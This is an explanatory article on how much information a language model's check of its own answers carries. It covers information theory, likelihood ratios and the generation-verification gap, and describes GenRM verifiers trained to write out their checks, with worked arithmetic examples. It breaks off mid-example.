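# Self-verification and generative reward models as sources of information in reasoning models

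## What a checking step can tell a model

In self-verification, a language model judges its own answers. Developers can use its verdicts to choose which of several attempts the user sees, to decide whether the model should try again, or to reward the model during training. All of these uses assume that a verdict carries information about whether the answer is right. That assumption needs an argument, because the model receives no new data between answering and checking.

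### One multiplication, checked three ways

Suppose a model is asked how many seats a theatre has if there are 43 rows of 37 seats. It writes that 40 × 37 = 1480 and 3 × 37 = 101, and answers 1581. The second product should be 111, so the correct answer is 1591. The model that wrote this solution is the *generator*, and the working before the answer is its *chain of thought*. The *verifier* is the model or program that judges whether 1581 is correct. In self-verification, the same model is both generator and verifier.

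Suppose the verifier writes out its check of 37 × 43 = 1581. It could go through the solution line by line, add 1480 and 101 again, get 1581 and accept. It could compare last digits and accept because 3 × 7 and 1581 both end in 1. Or it could divide 1581 by 37, get 42 with remainder 27, and reject. A computer program that did this division and accepted only a quotient of exactly 43 would be a *sound verifier*, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer. A language model that writes out the division is not guaranteed to be sound, because it can make a mistake in the division as easily as in the multiplication.

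Many verifiers are *reward models*, which are trained to rate answers, usually so the ratings can serve as rewards in further training. A *discriminative reward model* reads the question and the solution and outputs a score with no reasoning. A *generative reward model* writes text, usually a check like one of the three above, followed by a verdict or a score.

Verifiers matter most when there are several attempts to choose from. Suppose the model answers the theatre question five times and gets 1581, 1591, 1581, 1601 and 1581. A *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, keeps the most common answer, which here is wrong. *Best-of-N* sampling keeps the one of the N answers that the verifier scores highest. It returns 1591 if the verifier uses the division check, but picks at random if the verifier uses the last-digit check, because all five answers tie.

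*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting and best-of-N judging on harder work. It gave two models ten attempts each at long office tasks and had each model select from its own attempts. Each method raised the average score over a single attempt by about a point or less.

### A model that rereads its answer gets no new data

Information theory has a theorem that seems to rule out any gain from rereading. Write X for the data someone holds, Y for what they want to know, and I(X; Y) for the mutual information between them, the average number of bits by which X reduces uncertainty about Y. The *data processing inequality* states that for any function t,

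I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Let X be the theatre question together with the proposed answer, Y whether that answer is correct, and t(X) the verdict. Because the verdict is computed from X, it can't carry more information about Y than X does. The random draws a model makes as it samples words don't add any, because they are unrelated to the number of seats. In an arithmetic question like this one, X determines Y completely, because the product of 43 and 37 has only one value. An ideal observer who has read X would therefore learn nothing about Y from the verdict.

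How a computation can increase information has puzzled people for a long time. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) recalls an eminent physicist challenging him to explain how this could happen when it is impossible under Shannon's theory. Abramsky had no convincing reply at the time. He connects the problem to what logicians call the scandal of deduction, the difficulty of saying what a proof adds when the premises already contain the conclusion. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list the same problem first among three paradoxes about information. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength using only the rules of the game and its own play.

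The problem arises only because the theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no actual reasoner has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One is about facts you can't learn by thinking, such as how a coin landed when you haven't seen the result. The other is about facts you could work out given enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Thinking can and should change what you believe about facts of this second kind, even without any new observation.

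Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for information gained by calculation. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every arithmetical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2 in the logician's sense, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the distant digits of π as of that sum. Any other reasoner can learn from a calculation. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes a mathematician whose confidence in a conjecture rises from 50% to 95% after she works through a special case. The special case had only one possible outcome, but she didn't know what it was beforehand, and it bore on something she was unsure of.

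### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They begin with a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that a particular observer is able to use. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can reach:

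H_V(Y | X) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y).

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer always be able to ignore the input, so the quantity is never negative.

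The main example is encryption. An army intercepts an enemy's messages, encrypted with a public key it knows. With unlimited computation it could recover the plain text, so in Shannon's sense the cipher text X and the plain text contain the same information about the enemy's plans Y. But for a family V of ordinary text-reading predictors, the usable information in the cipher text, I_V(X → Y), is close to zero. Decryption, t, is a computation that raises the usable information, so I_V(t(X) → Y) is well above zero.

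Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to testing datasets, says instead that processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions concern different quantities, and Shannon's always obeys the inequality. The second wording is safer for self-verification because it makes the limit clear. A check can reveal what the question and the model's training already determine, but not that the theatre really has 44 rows and the question contains a misprint. The same limit applies to training a model on its own verdicts, which researchers call *sharpening* because it moves the model's probability onto answers it already rates highest.

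Writing out a chain of thought can help a model much as decrypting a message helps its reader. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes how a language model runs one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text it produces. Let V be the predictors available to a model that has to give its verdict in a single such pass. To that model, 1581 and 1591 may look equally plausible. Once it has written "37 × 42 = 1554, remainder 27", it can easily reach a verdict in a single pass because the hard part of the calculation is already done. However, a written check can be wrong, whereas decryption with the right key always returns the true message.

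### How far a verdict should move belief

Because checks go wrong, what a verdict is worth depends on two error rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is correct once the verifier has accepted it:

P(correct | accept) = P(accept | correct) × P(correct) / P(accept).

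The same rule holds for "wrong" in place of "correct". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(accept) and leaves

P(correct | accept) / P(wrong | accept) = [P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)].

The posterior odds that an answer is correct equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the verdict is when the answer is correct than when it is wrong. For an acceptance, that ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A verifier with a ratio of 1 accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of reliable problem-solving on this rule for updating odds.

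If a generator is right 40% of the time, the prior odds that its answer is correct are 2 to 3. When a verifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. This raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the probability that the answer is correct from 0.4 to 0.67. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, which lowers the odds to 2 to 21 and the probability to 0.09.

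Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct and 600 are wrong. The verifier accepts 360 of the correct answers and 180 of the wrong ones, so 360 of the 540 accepted answers are correct. Of the 460 it rejects, 40 are correct. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, and researchers call this 27-point difference the *verifier gain*.

The information a check provides can also be measured in bits. Before the check, a belief of 0.4 that the answer is correct leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. The uncertainty falls to 0.92 bits after an acceptance and 0.43 after a rejection. Since 54% of verdicts are acceptances and 46% are rejections, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits, so the verdict provides about 0.28 bits of information. A sound verifier that also accepted every correct answer would provide the full 0.97.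 Most of the information in this example comes from rejections, which are strong evidence of a wrong answer because the verifier rarely rejects a correct one.

A verifier that adds information on average can still reduce it in individual cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for individual cases, which can be negative. When this verifier accepts a wrong answer, the probability its user assigns to the answer being wrong falls from 0.6 to 0.33, a loss of 0.85 bits. This happens for 180 of every thousand answers.

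Real verifiers can be much weaker than this one. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports verification counts for a 70-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 385 problems on its first try. When it checked its own work, it accepted all 385 correct answers, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.15, which raises the probability that an answer is correct from 0.77 to 0.79. All 15 of its rejections were right, but they were so few that the average verdict carried only about 0.07 bits of information.

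This arithmetic assumes that we know how often the verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Both rates come from tests on problems with known answers, and they depend on the generator as well as the verifier. In the theatre example, if the generator's wrong answers ended in random digits, the last-digit check would accept one in ten of them and have a likelihood ratio of 10. If every mistake were in the tens column, like writing 101 for 111, the check would accept all of them and have a ratio of 1.

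### A second check, and what it shares with the first

Suppose the answer passes a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make their errors independently, given whether the answer is correct, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds that the answer is correct rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and belief rises from 0.67 to 0.86. If the second check had rejected the answer, belief would have fallen to 0.22. Five independent acceptances in a row would raise belief above 0.99, but only 59% of correct answers would pass all five checks.

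But suppose the second check just repeats the first, with the model adding 1480 and 101 again and getting 1581. This check was certain to accept whatever the first one accepted, so its likelihood ratio, given the first verdict, is 1, and belief stays at 0.67.

Most real cases presumably lie in between. If the second check still accepts 90% of correct answers but also accepts 80% of the wrong answers that passed the first, it adds a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, and belief rises only to 0.69. A reader who assumed the two acceptances were independent would report 0.86, which is 17 points too high.

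More checks of the same kind can't fix this. Gutiérrez models the problem as a blind spot, a fraction c of wrong answers that no critic of a given family can detect. Suppose c is 0.15 and one critic catches 70% of wrong answers overall, as in the running example. Of every 1,000 answers, 180 wrong ones get past one critic, 106 get past two and 93 get past three. The number never falls below 90 unless c shrinks, and Gutiérrez suggests reducing c with new evidence, other tools, human experts or formal checks.

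Majority voting has the same weakness and another besides. Aksu shows that with two possible answers, it helps only if each vote is right more than half the time. If each vote is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 35% with three independent votes and 25% with eleven. With many possible wrong answers, the correct one can win with 40% of the vote, as long as no single wrong answer gets more votes. A verifier has no such threshold at one half. The one described above is useful at a prior of 0.4 and would still be useful at 0.04.

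There is good evidence that language models share errors. Zhang and colleagues looked at 917 claims on which ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at banking, law and consulting tasks all agreed, and found that 34% of the agreed values failed the benchmark's grading. Some of these failures were requirements that all ten attempts had left out. Independent errors would almost never agree across ten attempts, so the attempts must have had causes of error in common. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when they gave the solver's text a higher probability.

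### Why checking can be easier than solving

The usual reason to expect a model to be better at judging an answer than at producing one comes from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. To check a completed Sudoku, you look through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for a repeated digit, but to fill one in, you may have to guess, follow the guess to a contradiction and start again.

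Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as factoring shows. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) points out that most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would need a while to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. The gap widens as the numbers get larger. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while the fastest known factoring method on ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

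Computer scientists write P for the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, and NP for those where it can check a solution that quickly. Nearly all of them assume that NP is the larger class, but nobody has proved it. It also isn't settled that factoring a number is harder than checking the factors by multiplying them. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) covers a paper by Google's AI system Cogentic which, if its proof is correct, improves the guaranteed running time for factoring for the first time since 1992. The new guarantee would only match how the running time of the best practical methods already appears to grow, so multiplying would still be faster than factoring. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that rumours of a much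 faster method were circulating in late November, with no evidence to support them.

These facts about problems don't establish how well a model can check answers. A fast checking procedure helps only a verifier that carries it out, and a model asked whether a Sudoku grid is valid may skip a column or overlook a repeated 7. Many questions also have no fast checking procedure. Checking that the theatre has 1591 seats takes a multiplication or a division, which is about as much work as answering the question. A claim that a plan is the shortest possible, or that no solution exists, may be harder to check than any single solution. Verification is "not universally easier than generation", in Gutiérrez's words, and spotting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as avoiding them.

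Researchers therefore have to measure whether a given model has an advantage as a checker. They use the *generation-verification gap*, the rise in expected accuracy when a verifier's judgments filter or reweight a generator's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest where such an advantage could come from when one model does both jobs. The verifier can notice where several attempts differ, which a single attempt can't reveal. It can also spend all its effort on one doubtful claim, or follow a list of checks that caught errors before. Looking things up in source files can help too, but that brings in new data, so it doesn't explain what a model can gain from checking alone.

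Even with all four in place, the verifier still missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. When asked to write new checking instructions based on its own failures, the model produced the same rule in two separate runs: a recomputation that matches the existing answers doesn't count as confirmation.

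## Measuring the gap between solving and checking

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a language model gains by checking its own answers. The models they tested are now several generations old and the figures are out of date, but later studies still build on their definition of the gap. They studied training in which a model answers each question many times, checks its answers, and then trains on the ones that score well in the check. Accuracy often rises after such training, but not only because of the check. In two of their runs, part of the rise came from the model learning to write its final answer in the format the benchmark required. They therefore measured the checking step separately, before any training.

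### The gap as a formula

Let x be a question and f the generator, so that f(y | x) is the probability that it gives the answer y. The utility u(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the average utility over all questions and answers, which is simply the generator's accuracy. A verifier g has no access to u, so it produces a score û_g(x, y) instead, and a function w turns that score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight gives the *reweighted distribution*:

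f[w(û_g)](y | x) = f(y | x) × w(û_g(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of f(y | x) × w(û_g(x, y)) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The simplest weight is a filter, which is 1 for scores at or above some cut-off τ and 0 below it. A gentler choice is w(s) = exp(s/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy after reweighting minus the accuracy before:

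gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers the theatre question from the previous section four times and gets 1591, 1581, 1601 and 1581. It then scores these solutions 9, 8, 3 and 5 out of ten. Only 1591 is correct, so its accuracy is 0.25. A cut-off of 8 keeps 1591 and the first 1581, each with probability 0.5. Accuracy rises to 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. If the solutions were instead weighted by their scores, 1591 would get 9/25 of the probability and the gap would be 0.11.

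A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap above 0.01, however good its verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the room there was to improve. Write A(x) for the generator's accuracy on question x and A_w(x) for its accuracy after reweighting:

gap_rel(f, g) = the average over x of [A_w(x) − A(x)] / [1 − A(x)].

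For the theatre question, the relative gap is 0.25/0.75, or one third. In a second, easier question, three of the four answers are correct and the filter removes the wrong one. The gap is again 0.25, but the relative gap is 1 because the filter leaves no errors. Averaged over the two questions, the gap is 0.25 and the relative gap is 0.67.

For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and correctness across the model's answers, divided by the average weight. It is positive exactly when correct answers get more weight on average than wrong answers *to the same question*. A verifier that accepted most answers to easy questions and few answers to hard ones, whether or not they were correct, would have a gap of zero, even though it would look useful if someone pooled the answers to all the questions. The gap is also zero on any question where all the sampled answers are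 wrong, since there is no correct answer to pick out.

The name has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) minus the success rate of whatever method picks the final answer. In the theatre example, one of the four attempts is correct and has the highest score, so this gap is zero, the best possible result.

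### Three kinds of check

Most of the measurements by Song and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,320 test questions. They took models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. All were *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Developers sometimes build self-improvement into that further training, which would have muddied the results. Each model answered every question 128 times and checked each answer once, in one of three ways:

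- **A label.** The model reads the solution, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Correct" as against "Incorrect". It writes no reasoning.
- **A written check.** The model justifies its judgment in up to 50 words, then gives a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of correct or incorrect.
- **A tournament.** The model compares answers two at a time and the winner of each pair goes on to the next round.

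Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way. Their results for written checks support this. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B all gained less than one point, although they solved between 11% and 26% of the problems. The results for labels are mixed. When the models kept only the 20% of their answers with the highest label scores, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points but Qwen-1.5 0.5B lost 1.4.

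Labels were erratic in larger models too. The same filter lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, while written checks raised it by 1.8. Written checks helped every medium-sized and large model, usually by one to four points.

The relative gap mostly grows steadily with model size, but these gains don't. With a written score and a cut-off of 8, Qwen-2 1.5B gained 2.8 points and Qwen-2 72B only 2.1. But the larger model had far fewer errors left to remove, because it solved 82% of the problems unaided, compared with 49% for the smaller one. The larger model's relative gap was 14%, and the smaller model's was 10%. In the Llama-2 family, the relative gap rose from 0.4% at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 70 billion.

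Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train the base model. Each doubling of compute would then add a fixed amount to the gap, and that amount would differ between model families. The evidence for a linear relationship is thin, because each family supplies only a handful of models and Qwen-1.5 7B had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model in the same family. When the researchers repeated the test on instruction-tuned models, the pattern was missing in two of three families.

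### Stronger generators, harder errors

Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers. Varying one model at a time, they found that the gap grew with the compute behind the verifier and shrank as the generator got stronger.

This shrinking could have two causes. A stronger generator leaves fewer wrong answers to remove, and the ones it leaves may be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the two by measuring error rates, which don't depend on how many wrong answers there are. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators, and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. So stronger generators' errors are harder to catch, and an acceptance has a lower likelihood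 ratio when the answer comes from a strong model. In later tests, strong reasoning models gained little from checking themselves, which fits this pattern.

A weak generator can do surprisingly well with a good verifier. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, the difference in accuracy between the two models shrank by 76%.

### Putting checks together

The three kinds of check often disagreed about which answers were good, so Song and colleagues tried keeping only the answers that passed several of them. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering with a label alone gained 2.4 points, with a written verdict 2.5, and with a written score 2.1. Using all three together gained 3.7. If their errors had been independent, the gains would have nearly added up, to about 6 points. The checks evidently shared many of their errors, which is unsurprising when one model carries out all three.

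Combining checks can lower accuracy if one of them is harmful. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the label reduced accuracy, and adding both written checks still left it 5.6 points below where it started.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a partial remedy for this by using 33 reward models and language-model judges in place of one model's own checks. The best of these verifiers picked correct answers far more often than the worst. Giving the better ones more weight beat a plain average of their scores by up to 11 points when the researchers fitted the weights to a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. Such sets are expensive, so their method drops the weakest verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest mainly from how often they agree. It needs marked answers for only about 1% of the questions and still beat the plain average by 17.1%.

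### Trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues chose two more tasks to test the idea that checking helps when it is easier than solving. They expected no gap on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, because answering a question and checking the answer both require the model to have learned the same fact. The other task was a small Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two block of a four-by-four grid must contain the digits 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid means confirming that the original digits are still there and that each of the twelve rows, columns and blocks contains all four digits.

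The results for the Qwen-2 family, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points, were:

| Model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On trivia, the gap stayed below one point at every size, and the same held for the other families. Sudoku solutions can be checked quickly and with complete reliability, but most of the models couldn't carry out the check, even though the prompt spelled out the rules. Three of the four gained nothing, while the largest model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%.

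Large size wasn't enough either. Llama-3.1 70B improved from 1.7% to 7.2%, but Llama-3 70B got worse, and Llama-2 70B's filter rejected every correct solution the model had found. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku, though they admit that they came up with this explanation after the fact.

The Sudoku checks were written out while the trivia checks were only labels, which weakens the comparison. Labels did work for Qwen-2 72B on word problems, but the experiment can't rule out that a written check would have found something on trivia.

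### Using up the gap

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the GSM8K answers that had passed the models' own written checks, and repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for small and large models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, this took four rounds. With labels in place of written checks, one round was enough to close the gap.

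Pass@k rose from round to round for small k but, more worryingly, fell for large k. This means the original model would eventually have got some questions right that the trained model would not.

For example, suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 5% of its attempts, but its self-check wrongly rejects that answer. Before training, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including the correct answer. If training lowers the model's success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 6%. Pass@1 on this question falls by less than 5 percentage points, which gains on other questions can easily offset.

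Song and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the verifier. When they filtered with the true answers, pass@k no longer fell at large k. When they used the 72B model to check the 7B model's answers, pass@k fell again, because even the stronger verifier accepted a wrong answer on some questions and the trained model converged on it.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reopened the question of whether models can usefully check their own facts, which the trivia result had seemed to answer in the negative. To control what the models had learned, they invented 150 facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models on these sentences, two sizes from each of four families. During training, they asked the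 models to produce the missing name and to judge whether a proposed name was right.

In every family, the models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a while they could reliably tell the right cure from a wrong one but almost never name it. More training usually closed this gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because recall collapsed while recognition faded more slowly and levelled off.

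After training on sentences that changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. This kind of check therefore cannot distinguish a current fact from an outdated one.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Averaged over the three, GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time. It accepted 82% of correct statements and rejected 64% of false ones, for an average of 73%. The largest Gemini 3 model scored 65% on producing answers and 83% on judging statements.

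The scores of 45% for solving and 73% for judging are on different scales, because guessing scores close to zero on a closing price and 50% on a true-or-false question. Subtracting one from the other is therefore misleading. The smallest GPT 5.4 model produced no right answers and scored 39% on judging, so subtraction gives it a gap of 39 points even though it judged worse than guessing would.

Likelihood ratios are a better guide, and they show that the full-sized GPT 5.4's judgments carry information. It accepted 82% of correct statements and 36% of false ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. On basketball games from around 2013, the ratio was nearly 7. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about the score of such a game, one of whom is right. The model gives the correct score half the time when asked for it. If it judges each person's claim separately,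 and its errors on the two are independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither.

A model can therefore recognise facts that it fails to recall. This doesn't necessarily overturn the trivia result, mainly because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their experiment, for instance by shifting a closing price by up to 2%. In the older experiment the model produced them, and these are presumably the errors it is most likely to accept as correct. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether a model can improve by choosing among its own factual answers. They think the older models showed no gap because they had already learned the facts in Natural Questions thoroughly enough to close it, but this is hard to reconcile with the table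 above, where even the largest Qwen-2 model got 59% of its answers wrong.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Inside-Out*. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A randomly chosen answer was right 13.3% of the time. Without any check, choosing the most common answer raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability raised it to 22.3%. They then trained a small classifier to detect correct answers from the model's internal activity. Choosing answers with this classifier raised accuracy to 23.7%, so even a check with access to the model's internals added only 1.4 points over choosing by probability.

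Their data also suggest why recognition helps so little here. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so no filter could have selected a correct one. Adding the true answer to the list by hand raised the classifier's accuracy to 32.0%. In about 9% of cases, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

These studies qualify the trivia result without overturning it. Models have factual knowledge that they can use when checking an answer but not when answering directly. They gain little from this knowledge when they filter their own answers, and would gain more if the candidate answers came from another source.

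Models may also reach that knowledge by reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could complete 95–98% of the facts when they saw the original passage up to the missing name. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when asked in other ways. When models trained for reasoning could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

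Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising GPT 5.4 from low to medium reasoning effort left its recall at 45%. It accepted more correct statements, 90% instead of 82%, but also slightly more false ones, so its acceptance of a statement was no better evidence that the statement was correct. The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning. A little reasoning may be enough for a model to recall a fact from Wikipedia, and further reasoning won't help it work out a fact it can't deduce, such as the score of a basketball game.

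## GenRM, a verifier trained to write out its checks

Most of the models in the previous section were not specifically trained to check answers. Developers can also train a model to do this, using solutions they already know to be right or wrong. For several years they mostly trained discriminative reward models, which output only a score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenRM, which writes out a check before it gives a score.

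### Verifiers as classifiers

The best-known version of the older approach comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and hired freelance writers to create GSM8K, the set of word problems that Song and colleagues later used. They trained a generator on some of the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They marked a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked the one it scored highest.

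A generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better together than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

Such a verifier is a language model with a small change to its output. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine which word is likely to come next. The classifier sets one vocabulary item aside and uses its logit z as a judgment of the solution. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the score for a solution y to a question x is

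r(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of −log r(x, y) over correct solutions plus the average of −log(1 − r(x, y)) over incorrect ones. This pushes the score towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for incorrect ones.

The classifier can't write out any reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often took shortcuts. A small verifier worked well even with a much larger generator, which suggested to them that it was relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" and not checking the solution thoroughly. Accuracy also began to fall when the 6-billion-parameter verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from. They attributed this to the greater chance that a larger pool contains a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

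### From a score to a written check

Zhang and colleagues replaced the special vocabulary item with ordinary words. In the simplest version of GenRM, the model reads the question, the solution and an instruction I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". It learns to continue with "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I).

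This resembles the label check from the previous section, except that the model has been trained for it. A probability is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because best-of-N sampling has to rank the solutions, and several may get a "Yes".

Since the verdict is now ordinary text, the same model can also practise solving problems. GenRM's training minimises a joint loss,

L = L_check + λ × L_solve.

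Each term is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text it should have produced. That text is a verdict in L_check (preceded by a written check in the fuller version below) and a correct solution in L_solve. The weight λ was 1/4 for grade-school problems. Some training on solutions made the model a better verifier on every task the researchers tried, but too much made it worse.

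The fuller version writes a check before it gives a verdict. The model reads the question and the solution, followed by the instruction "Let's verify step by step", written here as I_check. It then samples a check v and answers the yes-or-no question with that check in view:

r_written(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_check, v, I).

A written check can contain mistakes, so GenRM writes K of them, v₁ to v_K, and averages the resulting scores:

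r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × the sum over i from 1 to K of p(Yes | x, y, I_check, v_i, I).

Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. Repetition doesn't help a classifier, because it gives the same solution the same score every time. For GenRM, averaging reduces the effect of occasional errors, but not of a mistake the model makes in every check.

### Teaching a model to write checks

To learn this, a model needs examples of good checks, which are expensive to get from people. For the grade-school problems, Zhang and colleagues generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the Google model that had also written the solutions. Filtering for checks that reach the right verdict would let through many worthless ones, because a verdict has only two possible values. Suppose a model finds the mistake in 20 out of 100 wrong solutions and guesses on the other 80. About 40 of the guesses will be right, so the filter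 keeps about 60 checks, two thirds of them lucky guesses.

The researchers therefore gave Gemini a reference solution that had reached the correct answer, along with the question and the solution to check. They labelled the reference solution "Expected Answer" and instructed Gemini to use it to find any erroneous step. They then kept only the checks with the right verdict.

Some marks were unreliable, because the program that compared final answers sometimes rejected a correct one, and some solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore also discarded all the checks of a solution if half or more of them disagreed with its mark.

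GenRM never saw the reference solutions that Gemini used to write the checks. During training, it had to produce those checks from only the question and the solution being checked, so it had to learn to work out what each step should have been. Verifiers trained on these checks did significantly better than ones trained on checks written without a reference. Training on several checks of each solution also helped, perhaps because it kept the model from learning the errors in any one of them.

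### The cable subscription

In one GSM8K test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes out streaming subscriptions. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking them together. They therefore cost 80% of $20, or $16, so he pays $26 in all and saves $34.

The solution to be checked overlooks the word "each". It takes 80% of $10 to get $8 for the pair, adds $10 for Netflix and concludes that Tim saves $42. The solution reads smoothly and its arithmetic is right, and the classifier scored it 0.999.

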